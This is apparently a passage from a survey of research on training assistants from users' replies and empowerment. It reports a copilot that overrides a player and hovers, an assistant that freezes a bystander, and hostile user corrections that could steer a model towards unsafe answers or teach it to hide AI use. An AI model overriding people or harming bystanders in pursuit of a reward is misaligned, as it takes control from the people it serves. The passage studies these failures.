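An appendix describes a task without movement through space, in which a helper distributed three kinds of resource between two consumers with different preferences. The consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34% of the time when the helper distributed resources at random, and 7% to 8% of the time when it maximised their choice. Training the helper on the consumers' own rewards led to a similar failure rate of 8%.

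### Empowerment

A passenger in a drifting boat might end up in many places without having any say in which. Empowerment excludes this kind of variety by counting only differences that a person's own actions produce. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the standard definition,

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A} \mid s)} I(\vec{A}; S_T \mid s),$$

where $\vec{A}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions by the person and $S_T$ is the state that follows. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. Whereas the social influence reward uses the mutual information between two agents' actions, here both the actions and the future states are the partner's. The assistant's reward is its ordinary reward plus a weight times the person's empowerment.

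Du and colleagues compared this approach with inferring the person's goal. They simulated a person surrounded by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The goal-inference assistant kept a list of possible goals and updated their probabilities as the person moved. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
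|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

Goal inference was faster, but it failed up to half the time when the list was too long or left out the true goal. In these failures, the assistant put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck. An assistant maximising empowerment would have moved the block away.

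The researchers also tested an assistant with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant was a copilot that could override the player's controls but didn't know the landing site. It was rewarded for landing successfully, and one version also earned an empowerment bonus. To save computation, they estimated empowerment from how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because hovering kept the lander's options open even though it prevented a landing.

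Later work connects empowerment more closely to what people want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual policy instead of the best one for exerting control. They prove that, over a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment summed over time, $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward across possible goals, $\beta$ describes how reliably they choose good actions, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. Raising empowerment therefore raises the lower bound on that average. The theorem assumes that the person can reach every state and that their goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are much narrower. For example, someone writing an email wants very few of the possible texts.

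In the cooking game *Overcooked*, a simulated cook in a cramped kitchen scored 91 with the assistant from Myers and colleagues, 69 with one that acted at random, and 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward. Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people.

Poor results for goal inference may reflect the method used. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help with a building task without telling it what was being built. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the structure and greatly reduced the number of actions the person needed. An assistant that worked more like autocomplete built only 2.3% and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 240. Inferring goals can therefore save a lot of work even when there are many possible goals.

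Giving people more options can also conflict with what they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday destination, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason. An assistant that infers goals might correctly conclude that they want a child, while one that maximizes empowerment would count only the options they lose. But an assistant that infers the wrong goal may do something hard to undo. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, and their results support inferring the person's goal when the possible goals are few and well understood, and preserving options otherwise.

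### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to the user

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that a language-model agent's own effective empowerment correlated strongly with its success at web tasks. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) instead trained coding assistants to increase the user's empowerment. Existing coding assistants often write a large block of code based on a wrong assumption, which the user then has to fix.

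When a programmer writes routine code, each word is easy to predict and so has little influence on what follows. The method, Empower, teaches an assistant to write this predictable part and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. It starts from a partly written program, $\ell_{1:n}$, and finds the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta,$$

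where $i$ is the number of tokens in the continuation, $\hat\pi$ is a language model's probability for it and $\eta$ is a threshold. In the simulated tests, $\eta$ was 0.32, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.80 with base-2 logarithms. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the first three together have a probability of 0.90 and all four have 0.54. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and stop.

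This is only a rough guide to empowerment. Predictable text always has low empowerment, but unpredictable text can have low empowerment too. For example, the wording of a code comment may be hard to predict but have no effect on the rest of the program.

On 554 programming problems, a simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with a model trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. One language model both wrote those programs and simulated the programmer, but Empower still did better than the alternatives when a different model simulated the programmer.

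Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to compare Empower with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, and 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more. They accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower. Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so some people may have preferred it only because it interrupted them less.

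Like Hewson's algorithm, Empower doesn't use live responses. It learns from finished programs, on the assumption that a programmer would accept the text already in them, so it is better evidence for leaving decisions to the user than for learning from the user's reactions.

### Whose empowerment to maximise

An agent can use the same calculation selfishly or altruistically. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* defines the two policies for agent $n$ as

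$$\text{egoistic: } \arg\max_{u^{(n)}} \mathcal{E}^{(n)}, \qquad \text{altruistic: } \arg\max_{u^{(n)}} \mathcal{E}^{(m)}.$$

A self-interested agent and an altruistic agent both choose their action $u^{(n)}$ by its effect on empowerment in the next state. The only difference is whether that empowerment belongs to the agent choosing the action or to another agent, $m$. The altruistic agent tries to increase $m$'s control over $m$'s own future, rather than its influence over $m$.

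The researchers simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, with a separate agent able to turn each one. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger agent's pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the other back. When the right-hand agent was altruistic, the left-hand pendulum could stand upright even in some cases where its agent was too weak to do this alone.

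Altruism towards one agent can reduce the freedom of others. In a simulated flock of 100 agents, 99 maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gained control over its direction and moved against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up much of their own freedom of direction.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how an assistant can harm people it isn't trying to help. They placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. The assistant learned to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The table shows how often, in 100 layouts for each set of abilities, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

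| What the assistant can do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander was sometimes worse off because the assistant did nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, so the assistant had no reason to free it. A random assistant might move the box and free the bystander by chance.

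The largest difference appeared when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant did this to keep the bystander out of the user's way. The empowerment calculation modeled the bystander as moving at random, so freezing it brought less benefit.

The researchers also tried rewarding the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. A designer has to decide how much each person's freedom counts, and may not know who all the bystanders are.

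### Caregiving

*Computational Principles of Caregiving* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) distinguishes care from ordinary help by defining caring actions as those that maximise the other person's utility at a later time, when that person has to act alone. For example, a good parent sometimes lets a child struggle with a shoelace, because tying it would satisfy the child's immediate goal but the child would learn less. For elderly people, care aims to preserve abilities rather than build them.

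*The cognitive science of caregiving*, a later symposium by Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, describes a model in which a caregiver and learner interact in one period and the learner acts alone in the next. Only the learner's utility in the second period counts, so the caregiver may allow manageable risks or withhold help in the first. The best strategy is usually too hard to compute, and Kleiman-Weiner suggests empowerment as one possible approximation.

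Hewson prefers to maximise a person's reward, arguing that it already includes autonomy and freedom because people value them. But this objective covers only the partner's next step. Teaching would earn less reward if it made the partner's next reply less cheerful, even if the partner benefited a month later.

A caregiver still has to understand the partner. In the same symposium, Shachnai and Leonard report data from more than 400 US parents and their preschool children. Parents often misjudged their child's abilities and the value of letting the child try, which led them to take over unnecessarily. An artificial caregiver would need to make the same judgements, and a user's next message may contain little evidence about what they will be able to do later.

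### Options and care in the email exchange

The choice measures can favour the wrong draft when applied directly to replies. With the earlier complaint probabilities, the chatty draft (0.8) has a reply entropy of 0.50 and the formal draft (0.1) has 0.33. Immediate choice would therefore favour the chatty draft, because the user's reaction to it is less predictable, even though most users want the formal one.

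A more sensible measure would count the things the user can do next with the email. The formal draft is ready to send or edit, while the chatty one needs rewriting first. Two formal drafts would give the user more choice, but also more to read. An assistant trained like Empower might write the greeting and the standard opening, then stop before the sentence that accepts or declines an invitation. This would leave the decision to the user, but it would annoy someone who had already stated it in the request.

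A caregiver might instead point out which phrases make an email formal, so the user could write the next one alone. Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, found that people favoured improving a learner's knowledge over immediate efficiency only when the knowledge would be useful later. By that standard, the explanation would suit someone starting an office job but not someone who needs a single email for a landlord, even though both might make the same request.

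## Using the reply as a correction instead of a score

Suppose a user responds to a chatty draft with "Too casual. Make it formal." and a judge model converts that reply to −1. Training on the score can make the draft less likely, but the score doesn't specify what to write instead. A complaint about a wrong date would also become −1. Some researchers therefore train models on the wording of the reply. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, object to reducing such feedback to "coarse binary labels".

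Language models can already use a correction within a conversation. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 real exchanges, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with human annotation on the real exchanges. They agreed strongly on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, where feedback raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

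This improvement lasts only as long as the conversation. The next person who asks for a formal email may get another chatty draft, unless training turns the correction into a permanent change in the network.

### The hindsight policy

In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed a way to use the reply as a correction, with one model in two roles. The ordinary policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ writes a message $y$ after the conversation $x$, and the user replies with $o$. The same model is then given the conversation again, along with the user's reply as "a future user message" and an instruction to use it as a guide. With this extra information, the model becomes the hindsight policy, $\pi(y \mid x, o)$.

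The hindsight policy doesn't write a new email. The program only checks how probable it finds each token of the original one. For token $y_i$, which follows the tokens $y_{<i}$, the learning signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely. Suppose the chatty draft began with "Hey", which had a probability of 0.20 before the complaint and has 0.02 after it. Its signal is $\ln(0.02/0.20)$, or about −2.3. If the draft also gave the right day for a meeting, the probability of "Tuesday" might go from 0.90 to 0.91, a signal of about +0.01. Training would then discourage the greeting and barely affect the day, which a single score for the whole message can't do.

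In a very similar real example from the paper, a user asked for an email draft to be rewritten in a formal tone, and Qwen3-8B then gave strongly negative signals to "Quick", "Hey" and "Just".

The same comparison is possible for words the model might have written but didn't. With invented probabilities for the greeting, the signals would be:

| Greeting | Before the complaint | After the complaint | Signal |
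|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey" | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 |
| "Dear" | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 |
| Anything else | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.27 |

The average signal, weighted by the original probabilities, is −0.39, the negative of the KL divergence of the original policy from the hindsight policy. Training holds the hindsight policy fixed during each update and reduces the sum of these divergences over all positions in the message, so the model learns to write as if it had already seen the complaint.

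Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and here the model imitates a better-informed version of itself. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, describes an earlier form of this method that used feedback such as error messages from running code. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied the method to users' replies.

To keep the calculation simple, they compute the signal only for the tokens in the message. This gives the same update on average, provided the model wrote the messages itself. In any single email, however, "Dear" becomes more likely only because "Hey" becomes less likely.

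### A link to the user's hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases a reward $r$ that the user has in mind but never states. The first assumption is that users tend to send replies that bring them more reward:

$$p(o \mid x, y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y, o)\big).$$

The second is that the hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule, weighting each possible message by how likely it was to draw this reply:

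$$\pi(y \mid x, o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, y).$$

The signal for a whole message, averaged over the replies it might draw, is then

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, o) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = D_{KL}\big(p(o \mid x, y) \,\|\, p(o \mid x)\big) = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the user's average reward for the message and $Z(x,y)$ is a normalising term.

This result is weaker than it looks because $Z$ also depends on the message. If a better draft raised the user's reward by 1 whatever they replied, $r$ and $\log Z$ would both rise by 1, and the signal would stay the same. The middle expression is the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, which doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The link to what the user wants therefore comes entirely from the first assumption.

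The second assumption conflicts with the email example, in which the chatty draft drew a complaint with probability 0.8 and the formal one with probability 0.1. If the model was equally likely to write either, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $0.8/(0.8 + 0.1)$, or about 0.89, that a draft with a complaint was chatty. A hindsight policy that followed Bayes' rule would make "Hey" more likely, because the complaint is evidence that the draft was casual. The actual policy makes "Hey" less likely, because it is prompted to use the reply as guidance. The case for the method therefore rests more on experiments than on this derivation.

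### Results from real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations, containing about 50,000 messages with a reply, from the filtered part of WildChat. They then tested the models on four benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. IFEval checks whether answers obey precise instructions, such as a word limit. ArenaHard-v2 covers difficult maths and coding prompts as well as creative writing, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The table gives scores before and after training.

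| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Maths and coding | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
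| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. IFEval has a little over 500 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's improvement of 1.1 points means it passed about six more. Qwen3-4B gained far more on AlpacaEval but got worse at maths and coding. The researchers suggest that the method works best when a model can already interpret users' replies reliably.

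GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations, so the models learned from comments on other models' messages. To check whether the gains came from copying those answers, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them directly. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2, so imitation can't explain the gains.

Almost any extra text in the prompt might also have helped. Robert and Qader warn that even a random training signal can raise Qwen models' scores on reasoning tests, and they recommend comparing the results with those from random information and testing another family of models. The Olmo3 models serve as the other family, and their gains are smaller. Training on replies shuffled between conversations would provide the random comparison, but the paper doesn't report such a test. The smaller gains from unfiltered conversations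 still suggest that the content of the replies matters.

When a user asked for an email and then responded to the draft with "What is 27*4?", the signals were close to zero throughout the draft. Other unrelated replies also produced signals near zero, although some tokens that the model had been unsure about received a weakly positive signal. A change of subject may therefore count as mild approval. These are illustrative examples, so they don't show how often a reply produces the wrong signal.

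AlpacaEval and ArenaHard could also understate the benefit because they rely on judge models, which may miss the kind of improvement that users ask for. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. On real exchanges, a strong judge model chose that revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

### Learning one user's preferences

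Self-distillation had a much larger effect when a model learned from a single simulated user. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write summaries for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. After 50 replies, the trained model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original, and after 200 it won more than 95%. It did at least as well as an untrained model that had the user's preferences in its prompt.

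When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style too. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, such as avoiding emojis and leaving out filler praise, without losing the earlier ones.

These conditions were easier than real use. The simulator was told to comment briefly and only on the answer's style, so every reply contained clear feedback. The model that played the user also judged the results.

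Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, tested the method on three newer models, also with simulated feedback. The trained models won between 84.5% and 89.0% of comparisons with the untrained ones. In a second task, the models learned from which flights a user had chosen. Their accuracy in predicting the user's final choice rose from about 41% to between 62% and 74%, so the method can also learn from replies that contain no explicit complaint.

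Hwang and colleagues object that training on raw conversations leaves it unclear what the model has learned. After "Make it formal", the model might have learned that this user likes formal work emails, or that everyone likes formal writing. Their system first writes explicit hypotheses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises them as evidence arrives. Both the ordinary and the hindsight policy see these hypotheses. The method beat plain self-distillation in eight of nine comparisons, and in all nine when the system also kept summaries of past conversations, by 0.4 to 6.5 points.

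The distinction matters most when many users share a model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify pieces of feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, if one user wants a pasta recipe to be vegan, a shared model shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan.

### When hindsight misleads

A reply can contain information the model could not have known. If the user answers a draft with "My landlord is Mrs Ortiz", the hindsight policy will probably assign a lower probability to "Dear Sir". The change is right for this email, but a future user's landlord will have another name. Robert and Qader describe a similar problem in mathematics, where the informed version of a model has seen the solution and the ordinary version may learn shortcuts that depend on it. They also warn of collapse, in which the model's answers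 become steadily less varied.

Training a model to match a version of itself that sees feedback doesn't always improve it. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) reports that models that search for information often did better when they could see feedback, but training didn't reliably pass this advantage on to the policy that works without feedback. The models fell into repeating the same templates whatever the question, so comparing their behavior with and without feedback provided little training signal.

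A reply may also be too brief to identify the mistake. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) gives the example of an agent that invents a customer's details, looks them up and gets only the answer "user not found". The method compresses what happened later into a short hint for each turn and uses the hint for self-distillation. It matched or beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with one eighth as many practice runs.

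### Combining a score with a hint

*OpenClaw-RL* supplements its judge model's score with a hint. Wang and colleagues told the judge to count any request for a change as negative. If the judge finds a useful correction in the reply, it also writes a hint of one to three sentences. "Too casual. Make it formal." would get −1 and probably a hint about using formal language. "Thanks, looks good" would get +1 and no hint.

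The score applies to the whole message. The program adds the hint to the prompt and compares the model's predictions with and without it, much as in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. The loss for each token is the sum of two equally weighted terms, one based on the score and the other on the hint.

Two features keep training stable. The judge writes three hints, and the program uses the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least, because a hint that changes them drastically can cause erratic updates. The program also limits each difference in log-probability to between −1 and 1, so the −2.3 for "Hey" would become −1.

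The researchers simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher working with mathematics homework. The student disliked bold text, numbered lists and other marks of AI writing. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. Training counted as successful once the model's first answer met the user's preference in three sessions in a row. The table shows the average number of sessions each method needed, including two systems that store memories or skills instead of changing the model.

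| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When the users shared a model, hints on their own needed about twice as many sessions as scores, which we would not expect if a score discarded most of what matters in a reply. Wang and colleagues explain that the judge can score far more replies than it can turn into hints. The preferences were also simple. For example, the assistant's feedback counted as detailed once it reached 100 tokens, and a model can learn to write longer answers from scores alone. The advantage over memory systems disappeared when each user had a separate model.

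The quality of the hints mattered too. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the combined method took about 12.5 sessions with hints chosen by the overlap rule and 16.1 with hints chosen at random. Using scores alone took 15.8, so choosing hints at random removed the benefit.

In another test, the program compared only the tokens the model had written, instead of its four most likely tokens at each position. The average rose from 10.3 to 31.0 sessions. Kleine Buening and colleagues also use this narrower comparison, but their model adapted quickly. The two experiments differ too much in their tasks and definitions of success for us to tell why.

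### Rewriting the unsatisfactory answer

Jin and colleagues at Meta had already used replies to produce better answers for a model to learn from. When a user's follow-up contains feedback, the model uses it to rewrite its earlier answer. In the email example, it would write a formal draft, and training would make that draft more likely relative to the chatty one.

The method also gives the model a persona, a summary of up to five points about how the user likes the assistant to respond, drawn from past conversations. If $p$ is the persona, $y^+$ the rewrite and $y^-$ the original, training increases

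$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, p)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly each pair affects training. The expression grows when the rewrite gains probability relative to the original draft.

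A second version handles requests with no follow-up. The model writes 64 candidate answers, a reward model scores them given the persona, and training favours the best over the worst. This version learns from the user's history instead of from a reply to the request.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildChat. They replaced ChatGPT's original answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so a user's complaint may be about a fault the new answer doesn't have. In their main test, UserEval, OpenAI's o3 acts as a user and chooses between the model's answer and ChatGPT's original.

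| Training | UserEval win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the user's reply | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the reply | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Candidates ranked without a persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Candidates ranked with a persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

On UserEval, rewriting without the reply accounted for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained, and the reply added the other 5.7. On AlpacaEval, the reply added only half a point. The ranking method also gained most of its advantage without a persona. In a human study, ten participants preferred the two trained models to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

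Even vague feedback can be useful in mathematics. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out the first mistake in each of 10,000 incorrect solutions without correcting it, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". After training on solutions rewritten in response to these comments, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Meta's researchers discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the gain on the user-based tests fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues lost much less when they used unfiltered conversations. One reason may be that Meta's method treats every rewrite as an improvement, while in theirs an irrelevant reply barely changes the hindsight policy. Because of the filter, Meta's method still relies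 on a single number to choose which corrections to use.

Variety among users helped as well. Training on conversations with 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten.

### Is this still an intrinsic reward?

By Hewson's criterion, the hindsight signal is intrinsic because the system computes it from the user's reply. Unlike the other rewards, it gives each token its own value and depends only on the next reply. If a user likes a draft at first but complains about it three messages later, the complaint doesn't affect the draft's signal. Meta's rewrites are further from an intrinsic reward because they use the reply to create a training example.

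Under certain conditions, the token values do add up to a single reward. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, assume that a model's predictions with and without feedback $z$ are consistent with one joint probability distribution. They then prove that

$$\sum_i A_i = \log \frac{P(z \mid x, y)}{P(z \mid x)}.$$

The total measures how much more predictable the message made the feedback. Maximizing it is sensible when the feedback is the correct answer to a science question, but when the feedback is a user's complaint, it would reward the model for provoking the complaint. The model's actual signals can have the opposite sign, as in the email example, which suggests that the assumption fails for complaints.

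Shen and colleagues tested their analysis on coding, science and tool use. In one coding example, self-distillation rewarded a stock phrase like "To solve this problem efficiently" about as strongly as the choice of algorithm. Subtracting a baseline computed with an unrelated question largely removed the reward for such phrases and improved overall results. Shen and colleagues did not test users' replies, which may reward stock phrases in the same way.

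The condition Grześ identified applies to this sum too. The potential at the end of the message depends on what the model wrote, so adding the sum to another reward can change which policy is best. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026), however, treats the same sum as potential-based shaping and concludes that it leaves the best policies unchanged.

### Hostile corrections

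Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method doesn't by itself distinguish benign corrections from hostile ones. If a user insists that a correct date is wrong, the hindsight policy may lower the probability of the correct date, and training would make the error permanent. A score of −1 would also make the correct date less likely, but a written correction lets the user choose what replaces it. By repeating such corrections, users could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe answers.

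A sincere correction can also be questionable. In *OpenClaw-RL*, a simulated student wanted to hide the use of AI in homework. The model learned this preference in 11.6 sessions, about as quickly as it learned a teacher's preference for kind comments, which took 11.4.

As a defence, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose adding principles to the hindsight prompt so that the model can interpret feedback in light of them. Meta already instructs the model, in the rewriting prompt, to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. Wang and colleagues call for stronger filtering of training data. They also warn that a model trained on one person's corrections may absorb private information that attackers could try to extract.

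## Why the reward is hard to compute in open conversation

In the lamp example, the influence reward took one line of arithmetic because the agent had two actions and knew how its partner would respond to each. A chatbot can send many more possible messages and doesn't know how a person would respond to each. It also has to interpret replies in ordinary language and work out which of its messages the user is reacting to. Many researchers avoid these problems by training with simulated users, but simulated users don't always react as people do.

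### The messages the agent didn't send

The influence reward compares the partner's response to one action with an average over all the actions the agent could have taken. An agent in a grid game has only a few possible actions. The 2019 chatbots of Jaques and colleagues had a vocabulary of 20,000 words and wrote up to 30 tokens per message, which allows about $10^{129}$ messages. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

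Even with a short list of alternatives, the program would still need the probability of each possible reply. The game agents read these probabilities from the partner's network or learned to predict them over many steps. In a conversation, the program sees only one reply to each message. If a user complains about a chatty draft, the program can't tell whether the complaint had a probability of 0.8 or 0.1, or what the same user would have said about a formal draft. It also can't wait for the same situation to recur, because two free-text conversations almost never have identical histories.

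Even a reward that scores only the actual reply has to be compared with the rewards from other attempts during training. A "Thanks!" may score +1, but training should make the message that earned it more likely only if +1 is better than usual for that request. GRPO, the algorithm used in many recent experiments, runs the same task several times, often eight, and compares each run's reward with the average, but no real user will repeat the same conversation eight times.

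A program can, however, rewind a conversation with a simulated user. Bao, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), using an agent that books restaurants, hotels and trains. They removed random sentences from the simulated customer's replies before the agent saw them. They then returned to 150 moments where the agent seemed to have missed a necessary detail, and continued each conversation in several ways. Restoring the customer's full reply raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. Making the agent ask the customer once to repeat the reply recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% at the 105 moments where a later check confirmed that a detail was missing. Asking after every missing sentence recovered only 12%.

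A counterfactual reward requires this kind of comparison, which changes the message at the same point in the conversation and measures the difference in the result. The comparison is only as good as the simulated customer. The self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues needs no alternative messages because the model re-evaluates the one it sent, but the model still has to interpret the reply correctly.

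### Finding feedback in stored conversations

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for user replies that refer explicitly to the previous answer. They sorted these replies into one positive type, such as "thank you!", and four negative types, in which the user rephrases the request, corrects the model, says that it is wrong without correcting it, or asks for something the answer should have included.

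One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection in which many users were trying out and comparing models. After excluding offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained feedback. Only 9 of the 101 instances of feedback were positive. Users have no practical reason to thank a model, but correcting it helps them get a better answer.

The researchers then used Mixtral, an open language model, to find the same cases. It found 58 of the 101 and marked 76 other passages by mistake, although some of these were debatable. For example, one user asked a model how it worked, then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral marked the second question as a sign that the first answer had left something out, while the human reader took it as a new request.

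Mixtral did much worse without the list of feedback types. When prompted only to find passages that showed how satisfied the user was, it marked 693 passages, and none matched the human annotation. It often marked the user's opening request, which comes before there is any reply to react to. Asking for a confidence rating didn't help, because the model gave more than 96% of its findings the highest rating.

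Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The second user message contained feedback in 30 of 34 conversations from WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and in 43 of 74 from LMSYS. Feedback was even more common in later messages, and it was mostly negative. The LMSYS figure probably overstates how common feedback is, because the sample came from conversations in which the 2024 study had already found some.

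Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. Kleine Buening and colleagues used data from a filter that kept about 3% of WildChat conversations, the 2024 study found feedback in about a third of its LMSYS sample, and Liu and colleagues found it in most of the messages they labelled. The studies used different definitions and samples, so a designer can't assume that a new service will get usable feedback at any of these rates.

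Detection was also difficult for GPT-4o-mini, even with examples in its prompt. When it labelled whole conversations, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback messages. Current models would probably do better than either detector, but some replies are ambiguous even to people. When two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations, their agreement on whether a message contained feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

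Correctly identified praise can also be a poor reason to reward an answer. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they found that users tended to praise a model for answering a request it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety training.

### Does the content of feedback help?

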